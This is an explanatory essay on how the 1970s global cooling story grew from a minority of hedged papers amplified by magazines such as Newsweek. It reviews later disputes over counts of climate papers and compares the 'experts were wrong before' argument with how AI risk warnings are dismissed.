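# How amplified minority predictions get used to dismiss later scientific warnings: the 1970s global cooling story and the debate about AI risk

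## The argument that experts have been wrong before

When scientists warn of a danger, people often reply that earlier warnings came to nothing. The best-known example is from the 1970s, when a few climate researchers raised the possibility that the Earth was cooling and some magazines ran dramatic articles about a coming ice age. The world warmed instead, and opponents of climate policy have since cited those articles as proof that nobody should trust climate scientists about warming. Some people now dismiss warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. In September 2026, President Trump attributed both alarms to "the same people", as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears*.

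The argument has several versions, which rest on different assumptions. The American television host Sean Hannity, quoted at the top of Skeptical Science's *What were climate scientists predicting in the 1970s?*, asked how anyone could "believe the same people that were predicting just a couple decades ago" a new ice age. His version assumes that the same people made both predictions. Myron Ebell, in *Environmental apocalypse predictions have failed for half a century*, asked whether 50 years of mistaken predictions leave any reason to believe the current ones, which assumes only a bad record. The sociologist Anthony Giddens criticized scientists' method in 1999, saying they had used much the same evidence, heat waves and cold spells, first for cooling and then for warming. A character in Michael Crichton's 2004 novel *State of Fear* claims that climate scientists took up warming because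 a crisis attracts funding. The last two examples come from *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008), a review of the climate literature from 1965 to 1979.

### How a forecast becomes a false alarm

All these speakers inherited the cooling story by roughly the same route, which has four steps:

1. A few scientists make a prediction, usually a hedged one.
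2. Newspapers, magazines and popular books amplify it, so that far more people hear of it than hear of the work pointing the other way.
3. The conditions on the prediction, and the scientists who disagreed with it, drop out of the retelling.
4. Years later, speakers cite what is left against a different warning.

An amplified minority prediction is a forecast that only a small share of a field holds but that reaches the public, without its conditions or any mention of dissenters, as if it were the field's view. Only 7 of the 71 papers that Peterson and colleagues classified pointed toward cooling, yet later critics quote a 1975 *Newsweek* story far more often than any of the 64 papers that did not. These critics make an argument from past false alarms, claiming that people can discount a new warning because experts' earlier warnings were wrong. A false alarm here is a warning that is not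 followed by the event it predicted.

The press can amplify a minority prediction without anyone lying. Reporters need an occasion to write about the climate, and the unusually severe winters of 1972 and 1973 in Asia and parts of North America gave them one. An article can include every caveat, but its headline has room for only a few words, and the headline may be all that most readers remember.

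### Why some scientists expected cooling

In January 1961 J. Murray Mitchell of the US Weather Bureau told a meeting of meteorologists that the world's temperature was falling. He had averaged records from most of the globe and found a rise until about 1940 and a slight fall since. Nobody could explain the fall at the time, and Mitchell called it "a curious enigma". The historian Spencer Weart, in the American Institute of Physics' *The Modern Temperature Trend* (2025), describes it as mainly a Northern Hemisphere effect. By the mid-1970s researchers had found that temperatures in the Southern Hemisphere were rising.

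Aerosols were one possible cause of cooling. These are fine particles in the air, such as smoke, dust and the sulfates in smog, and many of them cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Factories had been emitting more of them for decades. But burning fuel also releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet by absorbing heat from the Earth's surface. Whether the coming decades would be cooler or warmer depended on which effect was stronger, and around 1970 no one had good figures for either. According to Weart, scientists on both sides agreed that any prediction was guesswork.

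There was already reason to expect warming in the long run. Rain and gravity remove most aerosols within days or weeks, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If fuel is burned at a steady rate, the haze therefore stays roughly constant while carbon dioxide accumulates. James Hansen and his colleagues made a convincing comparison of the two effects by feeding data on the 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali into a climate model. The model reproduced the size and timing of the cooling that followed, and in 1978 they concluded that greenhouse warming had become the stronger influence. The researchers who worried about aerosols were wrong about the size of the effect but right that it was a cooling one. By 2000, according to the American Institute of Physics, it was clear that human aerosols cool the planet on balance and had been offsetting a significant part of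 the greenhouse warming.

The ice ages have a different and much slower cause. Over tens of thousands of years, the tilt of the Earth's axis and the shape of its orbit change slightly. This alters how much sunlight reaches each latitude, and ice sheets grow and shrink in response. The Serbian engineer Milutin Milankovitch calculated these cycles in the early twentieth century. Hays, Imbrie and Shackleton (1976), in *Variations in the Earth's Orbit*, matched them to a climate record of about 450,000 years from the seabed of the southern Indian Ocean. They used the match to forecast a trend toward extensive glaciation in the Northern Hemisphere over the next several thousand years. The forecast covered only the natural part of future climate, leaving out effects such as those of burning fossil fuels, and only long-term trends, because the cycles behind it last 20,000 years or more.

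That forecast has not failed. Cardiff University's *Earth's natural climate changes may be predictable, study finds* (2025) reports a research team's prediction that the next ice age would begin naturally in about 10,000 years. Team member Gregor Knorr said this is very unlikely to happen because human carbon dioxide emissions have already diverted the climate from its natural course.

### "Soon" on a geological clock

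Readers can easily mistake a statement about the next several thousand years for one about the next decade, partly because of vocabulary. In 1973 *Science Digest* reported that the present interglacial, the warm interval between two ice ages, was due to end "soon". The article explained that geologists use the word loosely, to mean anywhere from 200 to 2,000 years, and that no reader then living would see the change. But its title, "Brace yourself for another Ice Age", suggested a nearer ice age than anyone in the article had forecast.

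Thermometers had recorded a fall since 1940, changes in the Earth's orbit were expected to bring a colder climate in the future, and the winters were bad. These coincided by chance, but describing them together in one article made them look like a single process that had already begun. An article from the World Economic Forum (2016) gives the difference in global average temperature between an ice age and a warm interval as about 5°C. Spread evenly over 5,000 years, that is a hundredth of a degree per decade, too little for any network of weather stations to distinguish from ordinary variation. The English engineer Guy Callendar had found a rise of nearly half a degree between 1890 and 1935, about ten times as fast. A change that people can notice within a few decades almost certainly has a cause other than the orbit.

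Some writers made the confusion worse. The climate scientist William Kellogg, reviewing a 1978 book that predicted a new ice age, complained that its author had "blurred his timescales cleverly", making it seem that the ice could arrive within a decade or so. Scientists were partly responsible too, since Weart records that a few people speculated about substantial natural cooling within centuries. But *Changes in orbit cause ice ages* (1976), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, kept the caveats in about 200 words. It included both the 20,000-year scale and the remark that natural and man-made effects might modify the climate in the short run.

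### Deadlines, conditions and comparisons

No one can count a forecast as a failure until its deadline has passed. *Wrong Again*, a collection of news clippings from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes much climate regulation, opens with the claim that no apocalyptic prediction whose due date has passed has come true. But some of its entries don't meet that condition. "Ice age by 2000", under a 1970 *Boston Globe* clipping, is a dated prediction that failed. "Another Ice Age?", the title of a 1974 article in *Time*, is a question with no date. "New ice age by 2070", under the year 1972, has a date more than four decades away.

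If a warning says that harm will or may follow under some condition, such as nobody acting, the absence of harm counts against it only if that condition was met. In 1971 the atmospheric scientists S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that a fourfold increase in aerosols, which they thought nobody could rule out, might be enough to trigger an ice age. Aerosols did not increase fourfold, so the absence of an ice age is no evidence against the calculation. However, critics and Schneider himself found that the paper had overestimated the cooling and underestimated the warming from carbon dioxide, which does count against it. The same think tank's list also includes a 1974 warning that loss of the ozone layer was a "great peril to life". Governments later agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible, and when people respond to a warning by removing the danger, the warning will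 later look much like a false alarm.

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as comparable when judging a new one. Much of the dispute is about which class to use, though the disputants seldom say so. The record is poor if the class is "alarming environmental headlines since 1967", but it looks quite different if the class is "expert panels that reported on carbon dioxide in the 1970s". The panel that Jule Charney led for the US National Research Council in 1979 expected 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and did not mention cooling as a possibility. Lasee (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Failed Doomsday Predictions Expose the Media's Climate Alarmism Double Standard*, used an even wider class, counting a biologist's failed famine forecasts against the forecasts of climate scientists.

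Rode and Fischbeck (2021) point out in *Apocalypse now?* that apocalyptic forecasts are "observed only in their failure", since nobody would be left to record a success. They collected 79 predictions of climate-caused apocalypse made since 1970, of which 48 had passed their dates by the end of 2020, according to the University of Bath's *Oh Dear! Only 20 Years Left*. Any such collection will have a success rate of zero, however good or bad the forecasters were. The 48 misses count against the forecasters who were confident of those dates, but they cannot by themselves show that such a catastrophe is impossible.

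### AI winters and AI warnings

AI has gone through periods of reduced funding and interest, called AI winters, after failing to meet expectations. Historians usually count two, one beginning in the mid-1970s and one in the late 1980s. The forecasts before them were mostly promises of progress. In the 1960s prominent researchers said that human-level AI, meaning AI that can do about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do, would arrive within a generation. AI risk warnings, which are public claims that AI may cause large-scale harm, up to human extinction, were rare then. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published one in 1960 about machines that pursue a goal their makers did not really want. Such warnings became common only much later, and many of them are conditional or give no date.

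Researchers who promised human-level AI by the 1980s were wrong about how soon it would arrive. Readers can fairly infer from such failures that AI experts have tended to expect too much too early, and can count that against a new warning that names an early date. The failures are much weaker evidence against a warning's claims about what very capable machines would do once built.

### When the argument is sound

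The argument is sound in principle. If a forecaster has announced ten storms and none has come, people have good reason to doubt the eleventh. The cooling story would justify similar doubt if most climate scientists had predicted an ice age within decades, if the conditions they named had held, and if today's warnings came from the same people or the same methods. *Were they really predicting an ice age in the 1970s?* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2009) locates the weak point in the word "they", which in the 1970s meant a handful of scientists making tentative predictions and the journalists who repeated them, but now means every major scientific body. People who remember the ice-age articles have good reason to distrust magazine coverage of the climate, but not to extend that distrust to scientists who never made the prediction.

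Whether a particular use of the argument holds up is therefore a factual question at every step, and different steps need different evidence. Counts of published papers show how many scientists made the prediction. Even scientists' memories are not a reliable substitute. Thomas Peterson admitted in Science News' *Cooling climate 'consensus' of 1970s never was* that skeptics had repeated their claim so often that "we misremembered the tenor of the times". Press archives show how far journalists amplified the prediction and which caveats they kept, and speeches and opinion columns show who cites it now and against what. Probability theory can be used to work out how much an earlier failure should lower belief in a new warning, but field data and experiments are needed to measure how much it actually changes people's behavior. For AI, researchers first need to establish who predicted what, and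 by when.

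## What climate papers from 1965 to 1979 said

In 2008 John Fleck, a newspaper reporter in Albuquerque; William Connolley of the British Antarctic Survey; and Thomas Peterson of the US National Climatic Data Center published a count of climate papers from 1965 to 1979. Fleck and Connolley wrote on the blog RealClimate that people had until then argued the matter through "competing anecdotes", and nobody had a systematic picture of the scientific literature. Connolley had spent years rebutting the ice-age story, so he was hardly neutral. But the three printed the name and label of every paper they counted, so critics can check the list, and some have.

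### Choosing and labeling the papers

Peterson and colleagues searched the electronic archives of the American Meteorological Society, *Nature* and JSTOR. Their main search terms were "global temperature", "global warming" and "global cooling", along with some less direct terms that they did not list. They then followed up references in the papers they found and in histories of the field, which made the list fuller but impossible to reproduce exactly by repeating the search. They left out conference proceedings and included a few prestigious reports that may not have gone through peer review.

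The table includes only papers that dealt with climate over decades to a century, which excludes most forecasts about ice ages. The 1976 paper that matched ice ages to the Earth's orbit is not in the table because its forecast covers the next several thousand years.

The labels are loose, because most of the papers contain no explicit prediction for the year 2000 or any other date and instead estimate the effect of a single influence on the climate. Scientists generally accepted that both carbon dioxide and man-made aerosols were increasing. Peterson and colleagues therefore labeled a paper "warming" if it estimated the temperature rise from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and "cooling" if it estimated the fall from man-made aerosols. They used "neutral" for papers that forecast no change, discussed both influences without saying which would be stronger, or said that too little was known. They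 excluded papers about changes nobody had firm reason to expect, such as more volcanic eruptions or huge fleets of supersonic aircraft.

The counts reflect which climate influences researchers were studying and which way they thought those influences pushed the temperature, so the 44 warming papers did not all predict imminent warming. A 1967 paper by the climate modelers Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald counts as a warming paper because they calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would raise the temperature by about 2°C, but they did not say when that would happen. The same rule applies to cooling papers, so it does not favor either side.

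By these rules, 7 papers pointed toward cooling, 20 were neutral and 44 pointed toward warming. Peterson and colleagues also counted how often other researchers had cited each paper up to 1983, as a rough measure of its influence. The cooling papers had 325 citations, or 12 percent of the total, compared with 424 for the neutral papers and 2,043 for the warming papers. Some scientists cited the best-known cooling paper to correct it, so a citation doesn't always mean agreement.

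### The balance when *Newsweek* wrote

The balance of papers shifted further toward warming after 1974. Sorted by year, the published table has 5 cooling, 10 neutral and 13 warming papers up to 1974, and 2 cooling, 10 neutral and 31 warming papers from 1975 to 1979. When *Newsweek* published "The Cooling World" on April 28, 1975, its reporter could have drawn only on the first group and papers from the first few months of 1975.

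Critics of the survey have a fair point about the years before 1975, when fewer than half of the papers (13 of 28) pointed toward warming and more than a third pointed toward neither warming nor cooling. 1971 was the only year with more cooling papers than warming papers, two to none. People who remember the early 1970s as a time when climate scientists had not made up their minds are right. But cooling papers never led in the running total, and by the end of 1974 warming papers outnumbered them by more than two to one.

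Scientists who knew each other's data disagreed about whether man-made dust was cooling the Earth. At a symposium in Dallas in December 1968, Reid Bryson, a climatologist who later campaigned publicly on the subject, showed a graph in which dust over the Caucasus rose along with the output of the Russian economy. He argued that man-made dust was enough to explain the fall in temperature since 1940. J. Murray Mitchell, who had discovered that fall, was on the same panel and calculated that there was too little dust to account for it, though he allowed that cooling by particles might one day overtake warming by carbon dioxide. Weart (2018), in *Aerosols*, describes the evidence that human haze could change the weather as tentative at the time, and writes that few scientists warned about it.

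### Rasool and Schneider's calculation

Of the 325 citations to cooling papers, 144 went to a single article by Rasool and Schneider. *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide and Aerosols* (1971) used an early climate model to compute how large increases in carbon dioxide and in aerosols would each change the temperature of the Earth's surface. In the model, each further addition of carbon dioxide warmed the surface by less than the one before, while each further addition of aerosols cooled it by more.

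In a 1971 paper in Science, S. I. Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that even an eightfold increase in carbon dioxide would warm the world by less than 2°C. They could not rule out a fourfold increase in aerosols within the next century, and they calculated that this could cool the world by as much as 3.5°C, perhaps enough to start an ice age if the cold lasted several years.

Both halves of the calculation had problems. An eightfold increase in carbon dioxide is three doublings, each of which adds roughly the same amount of warming. At Manabe and Wetherald's 2°C per doubling, the result should have been about 6°C, at least three times what Rasool and Schneider found. In 1972, three other scientists objected in *Science* to the assumption that most of the aerosol haze lay below the clouds, where it would change only how much sunlight the cloudless parts of the Earth reflect. In their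 *Response* (1972), Rasool and Schneider agreed that their conclusions were "critically dependent upon the assumptions in the model".

Stephen Schneider then used better data, some of it from volcanic eruptions, to lower the cooling figure and raise the warming figure. Skeptical Science dates his retraction to 1974. The 2008 table lists him as an author in the cooling column in 1971, the neutral column in 1972 and the warming column in 1974 and 1975. Decades later, in Discover's *Whatever Happened to Global Cooling?*, he recalled that he had talked about global cooling but had also "said what was wrong with that idea within three years".

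The correction reached other scientists slowly. David Kirtley, who has examined each of the disputed papers for the website Skeptical Science, found that Dunbar in 1976 and Barrett in 1978 still relied on the 1971 results without noting the corrections. Kirtley (2018), in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth and the Tricks Some People Use*, excuses Dunbar because the corrections were still very new in 1976.

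According to Peterson and colleagues, only two of the 71 papers described a cooling influence as a warming one, or the reverse. One was a cooling paper that Bryson had co-written and the other was a warming paper. Other scientists challenged both immediately.

### Two panels of experts

The National Defense University's *Climate change to the year 2000* (1978) reported a survey of people in climate research, which a research team conducted after the severe winter of 1976–77 in the eastern United States. The team mailed a questionnaire to 28 people and received 24 replies, 19 of which answered the question about temperature. The team gave each respondent a graph of past temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere, and the respondent drew three lines extending it to the year 2000. Respondents were to draw the middle line so that the real temperature was equally likely to fall above or below it,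 and the outer lines so that it had one chance in ten of falling below the bottom line and one in ten of rising above the top line.

The team then sorted the 19 by their answers. One expected a large cooling, three a moderate cooling, ten roughly the climate of the previous thirty years, four a moderate warming and one a large warming. Peterson and colleagues cite the survey as finding that the experts collectively tended to expect slight warming. That is accurate, but it makes the result sound more decided than it was, since the largest group expected little change. According to Kirtley, the world warmed by about 0.3 to 0.5°C between the 1970s and 2000. Allowing for a somewhat different baseline, that is closest to the 0.25 to 0.6°C range of the four experts who expected moderate warming.

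This survey is limited evidence because its methods had several flaws, which Stewart and Glantz described in *Expert Judgment and Climate Forecasting* (1985). The organizers picked panelists for expertise and diversity of views, so the panel did not represent the field, and most members had no training in climatology even though the report called them climatologists. They answered by mail, with no instruction in estimating probabilities and no chance to revise. The graph's scale covered only one degree, which may have discouraged extreme answers, and averaging the replies pulled the result further toward the middle. Stewart and Glantz could not test how much the averaging mattered because the raw answers no longer existed. These faults could have hidden some strong opinions on either side, but it is hard to see how a panel that expected an ice age could have produced a survey in which only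 one of 19 members expected a large cooling.

In July 1979, a US National Research Council panel led by Jule Charney met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Later climate research built on its estimate of the warming from carbon dioxide. In the foreword to the panel's report, Verner Suomi, who chaired the council's Climate Research Board, acknowledged large uncertainties but warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

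Peterson and colleagues emphasize that cooling, aerosols and ice ages appear nowhere in the Charney report. They conclude that if a national panel was urging action on warming, the consensus of the 1970s was not cooling. The inference is sound for 1979. But the panel's subject was carbon dioxide (its report was titled *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*), so its members had less reason to discuss aerosols than a panel on climate in general. A report from 1979 also cannot settle what scientists thought in 1972.

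### The list of 285 papers

The best-known attack on the count is *Massive Cover-up Exposed* (Richard 2020), a post that first appeared on the blog NoTricksZone in 2016. It lists 285 papers from the 1960s to the 1980s that supposedly show a scientific consensus on cooling. Kenneth Richard counted 220 of them from between 1965 and 1979, compared that number with the 44 warming papers in the 2008 survey, and calculated a cooling consensus of 83 percent.

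Richard reached these numbers by counting more than predictions. He complained that Peterson and colleagues had counted only expectations about the future, although the worry at the time was mainly about cooling that had already happened and the damage it was doing to harvests. He has a point about the worry, but he then counted papers that merely recorded the fall in temperature since 1940, along with papers expressing doubt that carbon dioxide mattered much. Only 156 of the 285 papers are in the category for past cooling and forecasts of more. He included others because they described uncertainties in climate models (30 papers) or a warmer past (10 papers).

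Richard's criteria are so broad that they would count some of the most emphatic forecasts of warming as papers on his side. Wallace Broecker's *Climatic change*, published in *Science* in August 1975, meets one of the criteria because it accepted that the world had been cooling since 1940. But Broecker argued that the natural cooling would soon bottom out and that, if man-made dust was unimportant, carbon dioxide would push temperatures above any in the past thousand years by early in the twenty-first century.

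Kirtley raised these objections in 2018 and added others. Richard had stretched "the 1970s" to cover 1960 to 1989. He gave no search terms, and in thirty years of literature he added no warming or neutral papers to those already known, which suggests he was not looking for any. His list includes three papers twice. It also includes about a quarter of the papers in the 2008 survey, all counted as evidence of cooling. Peterson and colleagues had classified only five of those papers that way, out of seven cooling papers in their survey.

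Kirtley's checks of individual papers are more convincing than his objections to the arithmetic. One of the 35 papers Richard highlighted is a 1972 study of animal migrations, included because it mentioned that armadillos had retreated south after some cold winters. Another, from 1984, reported a decreasing temperature range, meaning the gap between daily highs and nightly lows had narrowed, which can happen while both are rising. A 1974 paper by Hurd Willett asked in its title whether recent changes meant an ice age was imminent. Willett answered with "an emphatic NO", but Richard quoted only a passage playing down carbon dioxide.

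Kirtley conceded one paper that Peterson and colleagues seem to have missed. In 1972 George Kukla, who studied the ice ages, wrote that the mean global temperature might drop by about 1°C in the next hundred years, which falls within the survey's time limit. Kukla called his extrapolation "somewhat speculative", but many of the papers in the other columns were speculative too. Adding his paper brings the number of cooling papers to eight.

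### The 2018 recount

Six months after Kirtley's reply, *The 1970s Global Cooling Consensus was not a Myth* (McFarlane, 2018) presented a more careful challenge. This guest post on the climate-skeptic blog Watts Up With That merged Richard's list with the 2008 survey. Angus McFarlane removed papers from before 1965 or after 1979 and others he found irrelevant, which by his figures left fewer than half of Richard's 285. He also relabeled 16 of Richard's cooling papers as neutral or warming. Of the 190 papers in his final list, he labeled 86 cooling, 58 neutral and 46 warming.

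McFarlane listed every label he changed from the 2008 survey, and each change moved a paper away from warming or toward cooling. Applying these changes to just the original 71 papers gives 14 cooling, 20 neutral and 37 warming. Even by a critic's labels, warming papers outnumber cooling papers in that sample by more than two to one.

| Papers | Cooling | Neutral | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 71, with the 2008 labels | 7 | 20 | 44 |
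| Original 71, with the 2018 labels | 14 | 20 | 37 |
| 119 papers added in 2018 | 72 | 38 | 9 |
| All 190, with the 2018 labels | 86 | 58 | 46 |

The reversal therefore depends on the 119 added papers, of which only 9 are warming papers. All but two of the 119 came from a list Richard had compiled to find papers on one side. McFarlane also ran his own search, but the terms he added included "deterioration", "detrimental" and "severe", which Richard had described as the literature's usual synonyms for cooling. McFarlane named no matching terms for warming, such as "carbon dioxide" or "greenhouse". A search like that can show that Peterson and colleagues missed papers, but not the balance of the field, because nobody looked equally hard for warming papers they might also have missed.

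McFarlane's time limit was also looser. He asked whether authors expected the mid-century climate to continue or change "in the medium-to-long-term", and some of the 30 papers he counts as raising the possibility of a new ice age placed it several millennia away. Some of his labels are hard to defend. He moved a 1979 paper by Carl Sagan and colleagues from neutral to cooling, although in the passage he quotes, changes in land use offset the greenhouse warming "at least partially". He also counts Barrett (1978), in *Man and Climate*, as a cooling paper, although by Kirtley's account Earl Barrett expected rising carbon dioxide to warm the world by 0.3°C by the end of the century unless something such as aerosols offset it.

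Later writers have overstated the recount. May (2020), a critic of mainstream climate science, dropped the 58 neutral papers, calculated that 65 percent of the rest supported cooling, and wrote that one could "comfortably claim" a cooling consensus in 1979. With the neutral papers included, the cooling share is 45 percent, which is not a majority, let alone a consensus. McFarlane's figures for 1977 to 1979 also show slightly more warming papers than cooling papers.

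May also suggests that scientists simply based their expectations on recent temperatures, expecting cooling while they fell and warming once they rose after about 1977. Among the original 71 papers, the change came before temperatures began to rise. In 1975 and 1976, there were 11 warming papers and 1 cooling paper, or 10 and 3 with McFarlane's labels.

### The "prevailing view"

The most credible evidence against the survey is a sentence near the end of Stewart and Glantz's 1985 critique. They wrote that "one could effectively argue" that the prevailing view in the early 1970s was that the Earth was heading for a new ice age, and that by the late 1970s this view had shifted to warming. They worked among climate scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research and had no stake in the dispute, which had barely begun.

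However, the sentence is an aside in an article about questionnaires, and Stewart and Glantz gave no source for it. It also fits poorly with the history at the start of the article, where they described a debate raging over whether the world was getting warmer or colder, with evidence in the literature for each side. Richard quotes the aside and leaves out the debate. He also cites the article as proof that people still acknowledged in 1985 that the causes of climate change "remain in dispute", but Stewart and Glantz were quoting those words from the National Defense University's 1978 report.

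### What counting papers can miss

George Benton's two-page paper of 1970 shows that the labels are open to dispute. Benton noted that the world had cooled since 1940, said that volcanoes had probably had more effect than pollution, and calculated that carbon dioxide would add about 0.6°C by 2000 if its rise continued. Peterson and colleagues (2008) classified the paper as warming, Richard as cooling and McFarlane as neutral. McFarlane's label seems at least as reasonable as Peterson's. None of the three counts reports having several people independently label the same papers, which would have shown how often such disagreements arise.

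The count also depends on which journals are searched. McFarlane found 19 further papers in *Quaternary Research*, where ice-age specialists published, and labeled 15 of them cooling. Peterson and colleagues had one paper from that journal, by Mitchell, in the warming column. They described the researchers reconstructing the ice ages as largely separate from the meteorologists, so following up references in meteorology papers was probably a poor way to find ice-age research. That research included a 1972 forecast by Kukla and a co-author of cooling "more severe than any experienced hitherto by civilized mankind". Many such forecasts covered millennia and would have failed the time limit anyway, but a few, like Kukla's, would have met it.

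Scientists also say things they never publish in journals. In an Earth Day speech at Swarthmore College in 1970, the ecologist Kenneth Watt said that, if present trends continued, the world would be eleven degrees colder by 2000. *Forecasting global climate change* (2015) quotes the speech, but no count of papers would include it. A 1974 report by the US Central Intelligence Agency, which Richard quotes, cited the British climatologist Hubert Lamb as finding that 22 of 27 forecasting methods predicted cooling for the rest of the century. Lamb was counting methods, so his tally does not measure how many climatologists trusted any of them. The earliest poll that either side cites is from 1977, so for the years when the ice-age stories were spreading there are papers, speeches and recollections, but no direct measure of what most climate scientists privately expected.

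## What newspapers and magazines printed in the 1970s

People who remember an ice-age scare in the 1970s are mostly remembering magazine articles, since few of them read climate journals. The articles that critics cite most often have alarming titles but include many caveats in the text.

### Titles and contents

Peterson and colleagues searched the five most cited magazine articles only for forecasts of global temperature over the coming decades or century. They set aside passages about past climates and distant ice ages.

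| Magazine | Title | Forecasts for the coming decades |
|---|---|---|
| *Science Digest*, 1973 | "Brace yourself for another Ice Age" | No ice age in the lifetime of anyone then alive; a little more carbon dioxide could warm things considerably |
| *Time*, 1974 | "Another Ice Age?" | One forecast from a named scientist, who thought the cooling might be temporary |
| *Science News*, 1975 | "Climate change: Chilling possibilities" | Too little knowledge to extend the cooling trend; half a degree of warming from carbon dioxide by 2000 |
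| *Newsweek*, 1975 | "The Cooling World" | No temperature forecast from any named scientist; lower farm output for the rest of the century |
| *National Geographic*, 1976 | "What's happening to our climate?" | Four scientists who disagreed |

*Time* described "climatological Cassandras" who were growing more apprehensive about another ice age. In Greek myth, Cassandra's prophecies are true but nobody believes them, so the word implied that the pessimists were right. But the only person the magazine named as making a forecast, Donald Gilman, head of long-range prediction at the National Weather Service, thought the cooling might not last.

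*National Geographic* gave the fullest account. Reid Bryson thought aerosols from a growing population were the critical factor and that they cooled the Earth. Willi Dansgaard of the University of Copenhagen thought Europe might become cooler if its climate followed Greenland's with a delay of 250 years, but warned that pollution could completely change this outlook. J. Murray Mitchell suggested carbon dioxide might already be having a warming effect, and Wallace Broecker thought rapid warming might be about to begin.

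In 1975, *The New York Times* published two articles by Walter Sullivan, a few months apart, under headlines that pointed in opposite directions. One was "Scientists ask why world climate is changing; major cooling may be ahead". The other was "Warming trend seen in climate; two articles counter view that cold period is due". Either could be quoted to represent the 1970s, but the wording of the second implies that readers had already heard a cold period was due, which suggests that cooling was the more familiar story.

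Nobody can calculate what share of 1970s climate coverage was about cooling. Peterson and colleagues judged that there were too many newspaper articles to assess properly, and nobody seems to have published a systematic count since. The journalist Jack El-Hai (2017) mentions "scores" of cooling articles, in outlets from *Fortune* to *Popular Science*, but gives no matching figure for articles about warming. The press evidence is therefore a set of selected articles, which probably leans toward cooling because many of the people who made them famous were looking for proof of an ice-age scare.

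### "The Cooling World"

Newsweek's *The Cooling World* (1975) was a nine-paragraph article by the magazine's science editor, Peter Gwynne. He began with "ominous signs" that the weather had started to change dramatically, and suggested that food production might begin to fall in only ten years. As evidence, his second paragraph said that England's growing season had shortened by about two weeks since 1950, that temperatures near the equator had risen by a fraction of a degree, and that a single outbreak of 148 tornadoes had struck the United States. Only the shorter growing season is an obvious sign of cooling.

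Gwynne named four scientists, and none of them predicted future temperatures. Mitchell had measured a fall of half a degree in the Northern Hemisphere between 1945 and 1968. George Kukla of Columbia University had seen a sudden increase in snow cover in satellite photographs from the winter of 1971–72. James McQuigg, a government scientist, warned that the world's food system had become more sensitive to the weather. Bryson pointed out that the ice ages were only about seven degrees colder than the Earth's warmest eras, and that the recent cooling amounted to about a sixth of that difference.

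Bryson's comparison is easy to mistake for a forecast because it describes the cooling as a fraction of the drop to an ice age. It also implies a cooling of nearly 1.2 degrees, a sixth of seven, which is more than twice the fall that Mitchell had measured. Gwynne did not explain the difference.

Gwynne wrote that meteorologists disagreed about the cause and extent of the cooling but were "almost unanimous" that it would reduce farm output for the rest of the century. Readers have often misunderstood that phrase. Even El-Hai, who was trying to debunk the ice-age story, wrote that Gwynne had reported near-unanimity that the planet was getting colder. The mistake is understandable because a trend cannot cut harvests for 25 years unless it lasts that long. Gwynne's claim therefore depended on continued cooling, although nobody in the article had predicted it.

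The strongest caveat in Gwynne's Newsweek article came in the sixth paragraph, after passages on tornadoes, famines and the frozen Thames. Gwynne called the cause of ice ages a mystery and quoted the National Academy of Sciences, which had acknowledged in a report that researchers often did not know enough "to pose the key questions". He did not mention carbon dioxide, although by the end of 1974 more than twice as many scientific papers had pointed toward warming as toward cooling.

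### What Gwynne would change

In Scientific American's 2014 article *How the "Global Cooling" Story Came to Be*, Gwynne said he had never thought of his *Newsweek* article as a blockbuster. It ran on page 64, and he had meant it as a piece about "what a certain group in a certain niche of climatology was thinking". That is close to a minority prediction, but readers could not have known this from the article, which attributed its claims to "scientists" and "meteorologists" in general. Gwynne put some of the drama down to the magazine's style. He also said, "I stand by it. It was accurate at the time."

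He conceded more in Inside Science's *My 1975 'Cooling World' Story Doesn't Make Today's Climate Scientists Wrong* (2014). He wrote that he had been "over-enthusiastic" and that climate science had not justified the link he suggested between cooling and tornadoes. He also admitted that his forecast about food had "scant research to back it" and that he had not told the full story. He advised science writers to ask what a piece of research does not imply as well as what it does. These admissions are compatible with his defense of the article, because the fall in temperature he reported was real and the mistakes he admits lie mainly in what he connected to it and what he left out.

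In the same essay, Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, said that articles of the time had conflated the recent fall in temperature, sulfate pollution and the orbital cause of ice ages. He blamed scientists for being reluctant to explain the big picture and journalists for being too eager to supply one.

### Cold winters and expensive food

Bad weather prompted reporters to write about the climate even before 1972 and 1973. *The Washington Post* published "Colder Winters Held Dawn of New Ice Age" in January 1970. The articles of 1974 and 1975 were as much about hunger as about cold, because they followed what became known as the World Food Crisis.

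In *The Bryson synthesis* (2023), the historian Robert Naylor traces how climate became part of the food crisis of the early 1970s. World cereal production fell by 2.2 percent in 1972, the first substantial drop in more than a decade. After a poor Soviet harvest, the United States sold the Soviet Union 440 million bushels of wheat, about 30 percent of a normal American crop. By October 1973 American food prices were rising at 17.2 percent a year.

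According to Naylor, the weather disasters first became news for reasons other than climate change. The drought in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, drew attention because so many people were suffering. The Soviet harvest mattered to Americans because of a scandal over the secretly negotiated grain sale, and a wet American autumn because it threatened to raise food prices. Later in 1973, Bryson presented all three to the public as parts of one change in the climate. This explanation also suited President Nixon because it shifted blame for high prices away from his administration's policies. By April 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, was telling the United Nations that possible climatic changes had "ominous" implications for food and population policy.

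Reeves and Gemmill's *Origins of a 'diagnostics climate center'*, a history of a US government climate office, lists the Soviet drought and the collapse of Peru's anchovy catch among the events that scientists later linked to the El Niño of 1972–73. An El Niño is a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific that disturbs weather around the world, usually for about a year. Journalists and officials who treated such events as symptoms of a long-term trend were confusing time scales, much like those who confused slow changes in the Earth's orbit with the recent fall in temperature.

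### Popular books on cooling

Book authors had plenty of room for caveats but used it badly, according to scientists who reviewed their books. Lowell Ponte's *The Cooling* (1976) predicted that cooling could lead to billions of deaths by 2050. Peterson and colleagues found that Ponte struggled to give any good source for the cooling itself. Even Bryson, who wrote the preface, warned that there were "very few pages" he could accept as a scientist without questioning their accuracy, precision or balance.

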